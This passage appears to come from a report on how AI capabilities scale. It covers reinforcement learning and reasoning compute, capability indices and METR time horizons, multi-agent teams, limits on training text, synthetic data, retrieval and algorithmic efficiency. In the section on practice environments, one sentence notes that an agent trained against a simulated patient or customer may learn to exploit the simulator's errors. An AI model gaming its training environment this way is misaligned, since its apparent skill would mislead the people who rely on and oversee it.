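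The curve describes one model trained with RL on one set of tasks. A laboratory can start a new curve with a stronger pretrained model or harder problems, which is presumably why RL has continued to produce improvements for longer than any single curve would suggest.

Reinforcement learning (RL) takes a lot of compute, though. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published graphs of accuracy on AIME against the logarithm of compute. The points lay close to a straight line for both RL and test-time compute. Toby Ord compared the slopes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) and found that RL needed about twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain, so an improvement that took 100 times more test-time compute would take about 10,000 times more RL compute.

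Increases of that size were feasible at first because RL used so little compute. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL compute adds 9% to the total. A second tenfold increase brings the total to about twice the original, and a third brings it to eleven times. *METR Time Horizons* predicts for similar reasons that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL makes up a sizable fraction of compute spending.

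### Thinking longer and trying many times

A network does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes. If it has to answer at once, it must work out the whole solution within the arithmetic for a single token. Writing out its reasoning first lets it store intermediate results and build on them, so it can do more computation before it answers.

The other way to use more compute is to have the model attempt the same problem many times in parallel. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 5% chance becomes 64% with 20 tries and over 99% with 100. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and on some problems p is close to zero. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues measured the effect on a set of real software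 faults. The model's success rate rose from 15.9% with one try to 56% with 250, counting a fault as repaired if any try passed the tests.

Generating many attempts still requires a way to pick the right one. Where no automatic test existed, Brown's team tried majority votes and models that score answers. Both methods stopped improving after several hundred samples, even though further samples kept producing correct answers. Raising accuracy this way can also take many attempts. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of AIME problems with a single attempt, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring model picked the best of 1,000.

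Using more computation on each question helps less at the frontier. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use this extra computation. On ECI, the research organization Epoch AI's public index of AI capabilities, the Pro version scored higher than the ordinary one by 0.3 points for GPT-5, 1.8 for GPT-5.2 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. The largest gain equals less than three months of progress at the frontier's recent pace, and all three are within the index's margins of error.

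Test-time compute can also replace training to some extent. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found that a small model given more test-time compute could beat one 14 times larger with the same total compute, on problems where the small model already had some success. On the hardest problems, the extra test-time compute helped little, and using a larger model worked better.

### Nearly the same loss, very different scores

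In December 2026, Kaplan compared pretraining loss with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index. Faisal and IT之家 report the comparison. The table also includes Epoch AI's public scores with their 90% intervals.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124–131) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (141–144) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145–149) |
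| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (135–139) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130 (fixed by definition) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.3 (130–139) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.8 (140–143) |

AECI uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, as hugobowne notes in *Epoch AI*. Both sets of scores still put these models in the same order, but they are not fully independent, because Anthropic took most of the model data for AECI from Epoch AI's public set.

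From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss changed by 0.002. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o1 and o3 but scored below both. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. The Sonnet gains also came without an enormous training run. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and used less than 10²⁶ operations, according to Willison (2025).

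Pretraining still matters. GPT-4.5 scored about ten points higher than GPT-4o and was the best model of its time among those that answer without long reasoning. It also lacked the kind of training that produced o1, so comparing it with o1 means comparing a better pretrained model without that training to a weaker one with it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how GPT-4.5 would have scored with the same training.

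Kaplan's figures also don't distinguish the effect of RL from that of longer reasoning, because o1 had more of both than GPT-4o. A few open models help separate them. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of the same Qwen3 model. The one that answers directly scores 139.0 on the public index and the one that reasons first scores 144.8, with intervals that don't overlap. In March 2025 DeepSeek updated V3 using RL techniques from R1, and its score rose from 133.1 to 137.1, though it still answered directly. R1, which was built on V3, scored 139.7. The DeepSeek intervals are wide, but RL seems to help a model even when it answers directly, and reasoning seems to add several more points.

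### Did progress speed up?

If reasoning models brought a new source of improvement, other measures should show it too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this on four measures by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checking how well each predicts later ones. On three of them (ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the best description was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast. On ECI, reasoning models gain 14 points a year and the others gain 6. Several other accelerating curves fit almost as well, so the speed-up is better established than its exact shape.

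The date of the change is also uncertain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the change in ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, and the change in METR's measure to October. Post-training was already improving before o1, as the Sonnet models show, so the earlier date could be right. But Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and the estimated date of a break between two trends can shift by months when one of the trends is poorly known.

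The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. In it, models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, with five submissions and no outside tools. Laboratories have not concentrated their RL on work like this. That may explain the lack of acceleration, although the data cover only one year before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can mark the answers. Nobody has shown a comparable acceleration on tasks that are harder to mark.

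In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus credits much of the recent advance to symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and programs that verify answers, rather than to larger models. WeirdML's steady trend is also consistent with this explanation, because WeirdML is the measure that doesn't allow outside tools. This explanation overlaps with the one that credits RL, because developers also use RL to teach models when and how to use tools.

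METR's time horizon is the best-known of these measures and the noisiest. METR times skilled people on software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists estimates of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval around the last figure runs from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks and left too few failures to estimate the upper end of the curve precisely. The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

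By definition, a model fails half its attempts at tasks as long as its horizon, which Marcus calls a low bar. The tasks also suit machines. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to limits that METR itself lists: a program scores every task, no task involves working with other agents, and mistakes rarely have consequences. A horizon of 12 hours is good evidence that models now finish much longer pieces of well-defined work than they did in 2024, but given these limits, it doesn't mean that a model can replace a programmer for a day and a half.

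### Why the loss curve bent and the index did not

In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, while ECI and METR's own capability index kept rising with no break in trend. On 5 December METR published a possible explanation, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes. In this explanation, models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens. Better use of tokens can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes, and the balance between prediction and token use has shifted from one OpenAI model to the next. Neither index restricts how many tokens a model uses, so both measure the combined effect.

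On this account, RL and reasoning drove the index's rise in the years when pretraining was flat, and pretraining accounted for part of the rise in 2026. That would also explain why the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted has not appeared on the index. Returns to RL could be shrinking while better pretraining makes up the difference. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026, four points above the GPT-5.6 model that OpenAI had released two months earlier.

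METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that was reviewed less than its usual reports. The hypothesis would be easy to test by running successive models with the same token limit. If METR is right, improvement in scores under a tight limit should have sped up along with the fall in loss.

### Scales without equal units

Gregory Lewis's more basic objection is that none of these scales has equal units. For example, nobody has shown that a rise from 130 to 140 on ECI is as large a gain in ability as a rise from 150 to 160.

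The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(a(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, a its sharpness in telling models apart, and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. With a at 1, a model that scores 50% is one unit better than a model that scores 27%, and a model that scores 88% is two units better again. Those distances come from the choice of σ. Another S-shaped function could fit the results about as well and space the models differently.

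The benchmarks change over time too. From 2024 onwards, researchers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which Lewis estimates separate models about one and a half times as sharply as earlier tests. An index that relies on these tests may favour the skills that reasoning models are best at. METR's task set also changes, from very short tasks to longer ones, and its trend steepens near that point. The two measures might therefore both show a break in 2024 because they have the same flaw. WeirdML, a single benchmark without such a change, showed no break, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

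Time horizons have the same problem, even though minutes are real units. METR estimated time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to minutes, that one update would have added more ability than the entire history of AI up to Opus 4.5.

The objection seriously weakens claims about speed. "Progress nearly doubled" and "progress is linear" both depend on how the scale is spaced. So does the puzzle METR set out to explain, because the same progress may appear as a bent line on one scale and a straight line on another.

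Stretching the scale doesn't change the order of the models, and Kaplan's argument depends only on that order. For example, o3 still ranks above GPT-4.5, even though o3 has the higher loss. Results on particular tasks don't change either. R1-Zero, the DeepSeek model trained with RL alone, went from solving about one AIME problem in six to solving most of them.

### Teams of agents

Developers now also use test-time compute to run several copies of a model as a team. A lead agent divides a job, gives each part to another copy, and combines the results. Each copy has its own working text, so the team can read and try far more than one model could, and some copies can check the work of others.

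How much a team of agents gains over a single agent depends heavily on the task. Yubin Kim and colleagues compared 180 arrangements of agents in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). On a financial analysis task that divides naturally, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, even a perfectly coordinated team can't finish more than ten times faster than one agent, however many agents it has.

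In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam gives a reason to doubt that agents are ready for long projects. He compares popular extrapolations of how long a task AI can complete with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the tasks it completes in real research work are much shorter than the extrapolations imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability also grew far more slowly than the extrapolations had implied. He attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark, whereas real work is messy.

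A larger team does not remove this problem and can make it worse. If a project has 20 parts and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is about 1%.

The best reply is that teams can check and retry. If a reliable test catches every failure and each part gets up to three independent attempts, the chance of success rises to 99.2% for each part and 85% for the whole project. Mathematics with computer-checked proofs and software with thorough tests both come close to having such a test, which makes it less surprising that AI's most striking results of 2026 were in mathematics. But the calculation assumes that someone has divided the project into the right 20 parts and that a wrong part can be recognized as wrong. Neither assumption holds for much of the work Naam calls messy.

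METR has tried to measure the return on extra spending on agents. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models each had up to $10,000 to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already improved many times. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, so $10,000 should get them about 4%. GPT-5.5 managed about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. Agents were better value than people only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and all six models are now out of date. In METR's earlier tests, agents were also quick and cheap at small jobs but fell behind people as the budget grew.

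### A new method, or more of the same?

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki treats reasoning as a way to bring out abilities that pretraining has already created, and he describes RL as "targeted elicitation" of them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) calls the move to reasoning a paradigm shift, partly on the argument that pretraining might be reaching its limits. OpenAI's 2026 models have weakened that argument, but reasoning could still be a paradigm shift even if pretraining continues to work.

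A more exact test is whether one change cut the computation needed for some ability by a factor of about 100, as the definition of an efficiency breakthrough requires.

On competition mathematics, matching the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning through pretraining alone would probably have taken much more than ten times the compute. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4o solved about 10% of AIME problems, and GPT-4.5, whose pretraining reportedly used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4's, solved 37%. The first full version of o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, solved 74%, even though its pretrained model was no better than GPT-4o.

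Meta's Llama 3.1 models give a rough estimate of how much scores on benchmarks in general rise with pretraining compute. Meta trained all three models on about 15 trillion tokens, so their compute is proportional to their size. From the smallest to the largest, compute rose 51-fold and the public index rose from 115.4 to 129.0, or about 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Over the upper part of that range, the gain was closer to 4.6 points. At those rates, matching the 14-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 through pretraining alone would take somewhere between 50 and 1,000 times the compute. DeepSeek reported that making R1 took about 5% as many GPU-hours as training V3. By the same conversion, R1's gain over V3 would have required about 7 to 28 times the pretraining compute.

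These numbers are rough. They rely on extending the Llama trend beyond its largest model, where Lewis's objection applies in full, and they leave out the extra compute a reasoning model uses every time it runs. They also come from benchmarks that suit reasoning models. Results on WeirdML show no sign of an unusual saving.

RL-trained reasoning was a new method and probably an efficiency breakthrough for mathematics and some programming, but there is no good evidence that it was one for the whole range of work that AGI requires. Since o1, most of the progress with it has come from familiar methods: more RL, more tasks, longer reasoning and better pretrained models. OpenAI said that o3 used about ten times as much training compute as o1, and it scored four to seven points higher, a return roughly similar to Llama's. Further gains of that kind count as extrapolation.

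Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason for longer supports the view that scaling up today's systems could be enough to reach artificial general intelligence, since the method uses the same networks and works better when pretraining is better. It weakens the claim that progress comes from many small improvements, because this one change accounted for much of the advance after 2024. Laboratories used the efficiency gain to make more capable models, and they kept building larger ones.

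## Whether there is enough data

A laboratory that follows the scaling law trains on about ten times as much text each time its compute grows a hundredfold. Training sets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), while Epoch AI estimates 3.7-fold a year for language models. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that web text grows by only 3% a year. Epoch AI estimates that the largest public collections, before filtering, hold about ten times as much text as the largest training sets. If training sets keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the largest would match the current size of those collections in about two and a half years.

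### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published the best-known estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and revised it heavily in 2024. They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, the index holds about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number raises the median estimate to 510 trillion.

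| Stock | Median estimate (tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 trillion | 100–260 trillion |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 130–2,100 trillion |
| Whole web, including pages closed to search engines | 3,100 trillion | 1,900–5,200 trillion |
| Images, converted to tokens | 300 trillion | none given |
| Video, converted to tokens | 1,350 trillion | none given |

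Much of this text is of poor quality. The team judged that, after removing duplicates, laboratories could use 10% to 40% of it without making their models noticeably worse, and that training on the good part repeatedly could be worth as much as having up to five times more text. Epoch AI's summary, also titled *Will we run out of data?*, puts the usable stock, adjusted for quality and repetition, at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If past trends continued, a single training run would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Laboratories that train smaller models on more text, to make them cheaper to run, would reach the limit sooner.

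Epoch's 2022 version of this forecast, that high-quality text would run out in 2024, has already failed. It allowed for only about 10 trillion high-quality tokens, half of them from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train a model better than curated collections, and that models can be trained on the same text several times with little harm. The estimate of usable text rose about thirtyfold in two years, although the web had barely changed. Because the amount of usable text depends so much on technique, the 2028 date is somewhat doubtful too. Current figures also conflict. Bengio and colleagues give roughly 10 trillion tokens for high-quality public text, but DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than three times that, though its corpus is not limited to web text.

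### A run with a hundred times the compute

Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Suppose all of it went into pretraining, at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Since C ≈ 6ND and N = D/20,

D = √(20C/6)

This gives 41 trillion tokens and a model with 2 trillion parameters. With 100 times the compute, both grow tenfold, to about 410 trillion tokens and 20 trillion parameters. That many tokens is more than the central estimate of the usable stock, which already allows for repetition. The indexed web has 510 trillion tokens, and 10% to 40% of that is 51 to 204 trillion distinct tokens, so the run would have to go through them two to eight times.

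A laboratory that ran short of text could still improve its model by making it larger. With only 100 trillion tokens, each used once, it could spend the same compute on a model four times larger. With the corrected constants for Hoffmann's formula (A is about 482 and B about 2,085), the reducible loss would be 0.023 instead of 0.021, which is about the same effect as losing 40% of the compute. Epoch AI did a similar calculation with the text fixed at 300 trillion tokens and found that enlarging the model alone could be equivalent to up to another hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off. The larger model would cost four times as much to run, and both calculations apply the formula far beyond the range of the experiments it was based on. They still suggest that a shortage of text would make scaling more expensive for some time before making it useless.

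Published training set sizes have stopped growing. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, and growth of 2.5 times a year would have taken the largest sets past 100 trillion by mid-2026. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion for the larger of its two models. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but OpenAI has not published a count, and Epoch lists only 23 trillion for the smaller gpt-oss model. The leading American companies keep their figures secret, so the plateau may be confined to companies that publish. It could also reflect a preference for better text over more text. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than in the years before, so a shortage of text has not yet stopped pretraining from improving.

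DeepSeek's design also shows how loosely the 20-token rule fits current models. The larger V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them on each token. Its training set has 20 tokens per parameter, or about 670 per parameter in use. Under the rule, the amount of computation used in training corresponds to fewer than 6 trillion tokens. Designs that save compute in this way can therefore use up text faster than the forecast assumed.

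### Reading the same text again

Niklas Muennighoff's team measured what repetition costs. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, some of them for as many as 1,500 passes over the same text. They found that U distinct tokens, read R more times after the first pass, are worth about as much as

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

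fresh tokens, with R\* around 15. Four passes are therefore worth 3.7 passes of new text, 16 passes are worth about 10.5, and no number of passes is worth more than 16. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss ended up only 0.5% higher than that of the same model after one pass over 178 billion tokens.

This formula allows repetition to become useless but never harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that it does become harmful, because the model starts to memorize its training text and predicts new text less well. Each further pass did more damage than the one before, and larger models suffered more. In its simplest form, their correction adds a penalty to the loss:

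P·R·N/U

The correction changes the best model size and number of passes through the data for a given amount of computation. For 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, Hoffmann's formula, which treats repeated text as new, gives a 700-million-parameter model and ten passes. Lovelace's team recommends 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The team trained both models, and the larger did better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 20.4.

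With 20 trillion parameters and, say, 130 trillion distinct tokens, the hundredfold run would have about 0.15 parameters per distinct token, compared with 4.4 for the 2.2-billion-parameter model. The correction therefore suggests that three passes would do little harm, if results from such small models hold at that size.

Laboratories can also use more compute to get more out of each token. Weight decay, a standard technique that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training, makes memorizing harder. In experiments by Lovelace's team, setting it to ten times the usual strength cut the penalty by about 70%. Kim and colleagues limited themselves to 200 million tokens but set no limit on compute. They used up to about 30 times the usual weight decay, trained several models independently and averaged their predictions. They estimated that the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times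 as much text to do as well, even with unlimited compute. They then trained one small model to imitate an average of eight, and it kept 83% of the benefit from averaging. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, hid random parts of the input during training, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

These savings would help a laboratory that has plenty of compute but too little text. However, 200 million tokens is less than a hundred-thousandth of DeepSeek's training set, and only an extrapolation suggests that the fivefold saving would hold at larger sizes. Ordinary repetition is already routine. For example, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists how many passes the model's developers made over each source.

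### Better text, other media and private collections

Filtering makes the same web text more useful for training, and it was one of the main reasons the 2022 forecast failed. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues cite, the best results came from a tenth of the raw crawl, and adding the rest worked no better than repeating that tenth. They expect only modest further gains from better text selection. Adding a different kind of text can help more. Muennighoff's team found that mixing Python code into English training text could help as much as doubling the number of tokens, even on tests that involved no programming.

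At 30 tokens per second, the table's estimate for video amounts to about 1.4 million years of footage, but Villalobos and colleagues concluded that images and video could not prevent a shortage. Bengio and colleagues give a higher range for video, up to 10 quadrillion tokens, but note that a frame carries less meaning than a paragraph and that extracting the useful part will take new techniques. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, reports in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) that training on text and images together improved the model's handling of both.

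Private text is plentiful but hard to get. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms and messaging services each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, and think that using all of it would postpone the shortage by about a year and a half. They doubt that anyone will, because people wrote those messages without expecting a company to train on them, the quality is probably low, and the collections belong to competing firms. Companies have instead bought access to particular sources. PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out of human-written text* described deals for Reddit posts and news articles in 2024, and DeepSeek names licensed data as one of its two main sources for pretraining. Paying people to write is useful for specialist material but impractical for producing text in bulk. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would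 produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Records of people using the models are another source of data. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or more than 36 trillion a year, about as many as Common Crawl's high-quality text contains. But most of what a laboratory could learn from these records is in what users add, such as a correction, an unfamiliar document, or a complaint that the code didn't run. Users add much less text than the models produce, though it comes from real work and shows where the model fails.

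### When models write their own training data

A model can produce unlimited text, but other models may not be able to learn from it. Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* describes an early warning. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a Meta language model on the output of the one before, and the model got worse. Researchers call this model collapse.

When each model trains only on text written by the previous one, rare things disappear first. Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If none does, no later model can learn about it. Each generation loses more of the unusual material and adds its own mistakes, so the text becomes more uniform and less accurate.

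Collapse depends on synthetic text replacing human text. Shumailov's team found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data, and Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) avoided collapse by adding each generation's output to the existing data. Laboratories have kept their human text, so they can easily avoid training on synthetic text alone. The web is harder to keep free of synthetic text, and DeepSeek filters out pages that look mass-produced by software, citing the risk of collapse.

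Keeping the old text prevents damage, but for a model to learn anything new from its own output, information has to come from somewhere else. It can come from a source document, which the model rewrites as a dialogue or a set of questions. It can also come from a stronger model that writes the text, although that does not help the company with the strongest model. The most productive outside source is a check on the model's answers.

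Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 10% of its attempts. If it trained on all its attempts, 90% of the examples would be wrong. A perfect checker would remove all the wrong ones, so the model would train on solutions far better than its average attempt. But if the checker accepted every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, it would keep 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones out of 1,000 attempts, so 31% of the training examples would be wrong. On a problem that the model solves half the time, the same checker would leave fewer than 5% wrong. A slightly unreliable checker that is good enough for easy problems is therefore poor for the hard ones, from which a model has the most to learn.

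This is why synthetic data has worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the result. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad geometry problems, learned entirely from generated examples. Bengio and colleagues warn that collapse remains a risk in creative writing, strategic planning and forming scientific hypotheses. Separate models trained as checkers might extend the method to such work, but the researchers call this largely theoretical.

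Generated and reworked material already makes up a large part of some training sets. *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open project, released about 21.6 terabytes of training data, of which only 5.3 terabytes are web and question-answering text. Most of the rest is mathematical solutions, code reasoning, rewrites, planning exercises and games. A count of web pages therefore no longer measures the supply of training data, although file sizes don't show how much each part helped.

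### Practice environments

RL produces data in another way. Developers build an environment, which consists of a task, tools for working on it, and a test of the result. For example, a program can undo an old bug fix in a software project, give the model the broken code and the original bug report, and run the project's tests on the model's changes. Each attempt creates a new record of actions and consequences that nobody had to write. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) combined a large-scale pipeline for generating such tasks with RL in real and simulated environments.

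With environments, a laboratory can turn compute into data. A million tasks with sixteen attempts each, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, yield 160 billion tokens. That is only about 0.5% of DeepSeek's pretraining set, and if each attempt is graded only as a pass or a fail, there are just 16 million results to learn from. The data is still valuable because it shows what this particular model gets wrong. A laboratory can also make harder tasks as the model improves, which it can't do with text from the web.

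*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that self-generated data from simulations and the real world may overcome a shortage of good text "relatively smoothly". That is plausible for software and mathematics, where building an environment can be largely automatic and an attempt takes minutes. It is much less plausible for managing a hospital ward or deciding which drug to develop. A simulated patient or customer is a model, and an agent that trains against it may learn to exploit its errors. Real experience avoids that problem but arrives slowly. If a decision takes six months to show its effect, trials run one after another give only two results a year, and more compute does not speed them up.

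A shortage of data is therefore likely to affect some abilities more than others. Models could keep improving at work that a program can check while running out of good examples of other work, and AGI has to do both. Training on checkable tasks might teach general habits, such as testing an idea before relying on it, that also help with other work. If they help enough, the limit on human text matters much less. If not, added scale will improve what models already do well, and the remaining abilities will have to come from slow real-world experience or from a training method that needs fewer examples.

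### Looking things up

A model doesn't need to learn a fact in training if it can look it up while it works. With retrieval, a program searches a database or the web for passages related to the question and adds them to the text the model is reading. The model then answers using both the passages and its parameters. Agents can also save notes to a file and read them in a later session.

Retrieval can replace a good deal of the knowledge a model stores in its parameters. Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2022). Every 64 tokens, their model, RETRO, searched a database of 2 trillion tokens for passages similar to the text it had just processed. It predicted text about as well as GPT-3 with one twenty-fifth of the parameters. Part of the gain came from copying passages that closely matched the test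 text, so the advantage would be smaller on new material.

Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) found that retrieval helped most with questions about little-known subjects, on which larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Larger models did much better on well-known subjects. On those subjects, the retrieved passages sometimes caused errors on questions a model would otherwise have answered correctly.

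Retrieval helps much less with skills than with facts. A model with a mathematics library still has to recognize which theorem applies, search for it in the right terms and use it correctly, all skills it learns in training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved on competition problems through practice, without access to any new facts. Notes have a similar limit, because they preserve only what the agent wrote down and leave its parameters unchanged. Retrieval could make the first AGI much smaller than proponents of scaling expect if large models owe their strength mainly to the facts they store, but it would reduce the size little if larger models are stronger mainly because they reason better.

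## Whether algorithms improve in small steps or in leaps

Better data filtering, retrieval and training in reasoning all let a laboratory get better results from the same amount of computation. The scale-up view expects such gains to keep coming as a long run of modest improvements, whereas an efficiency breakthrough would be a single enormous gain. It is impossible to tell which has happened from the total gain in a year. Ten changes that each make training 1.2 times as efficient multiply to about sixfold, and one idea could give the same figure even if everything else tried that year failed. Telling the two apart requires testing the changes one by one, which few people have done.

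### Measuring what compute does not explain

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a level that once took 10²⁴ operations now takes 10²³, efficiency has risen tenfold. Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early measurement in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They found that by 2019 a network could match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with 44 times less compute. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Over the same period, hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have gained a factor of 11.

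A laboratory that knows its own scaling curves can split its growth in effective compute directly into a compute factor and an algorithm factor. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains how with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. From the 2025 scaling curve, it works out that the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model. Then

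- effective compute grew by 10²⁶ / 10²⁵ = 10
- training compute grew by 3 × 10²⁵ / 10²⁵ = 3
- algorithmic efficiency grew by 10 / 3 ≈ 3.3

Because the factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which gives 48% to compute and 52% to algorithms.

Outsiders don't have these curves. They estimate how much performance usually rises with compute, subtract that from the total rise, and attribute the remainder to algorithms. Economists measure productivity growth similarly. The remainder includes gains from cleaner data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, along with any error in the estimated effect of compute. The calculation credits the whole gain from longer reasoning to algorithms, even though longer reasoning takes extra compute when the model runs.

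### Estimates from twofold to fiftyfold a year

Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI produced the standard historical estimate in 2024. They analyzed hundreds of language models and concluded that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen 2.8-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures: a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about threefold that researchers derived from the prices of open models.

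A newer estimate is about twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI uses the same approach for ECI, with different units. They then assumed that

C = k·ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k the gain from extra compute, and b the quality of the methods. Models in the same family share a training recipe, so b stays fixed and the differences between them reveal k. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168.

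The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute for the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, which would add 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units, leaving 0.28 for everything else. Ho's team did the calculation model by model, excluding distilled models, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 5.9, they put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at roughly sixfold a year. With compute also growing fivefold, effective compute would grow about thirtyfold a year, and algorithms would account for slightly more than half of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

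The sixfold figure is fragile because it depends heavily on k. The first Llama family gives a k of 0.18 and a gain of fivefold a year, and Llama 2 gives 0.20 and fourfold. Llama 3.1 gives only 0.12, which attributes less of the progress to compute and more to algorithms, and raises the estimate to twentyfold. Ho's team distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. With statistical error included, their estimates range from a factor of 1 a year, which is no progress, to a factor of 50, which is half an efficiency breakthrough every year.

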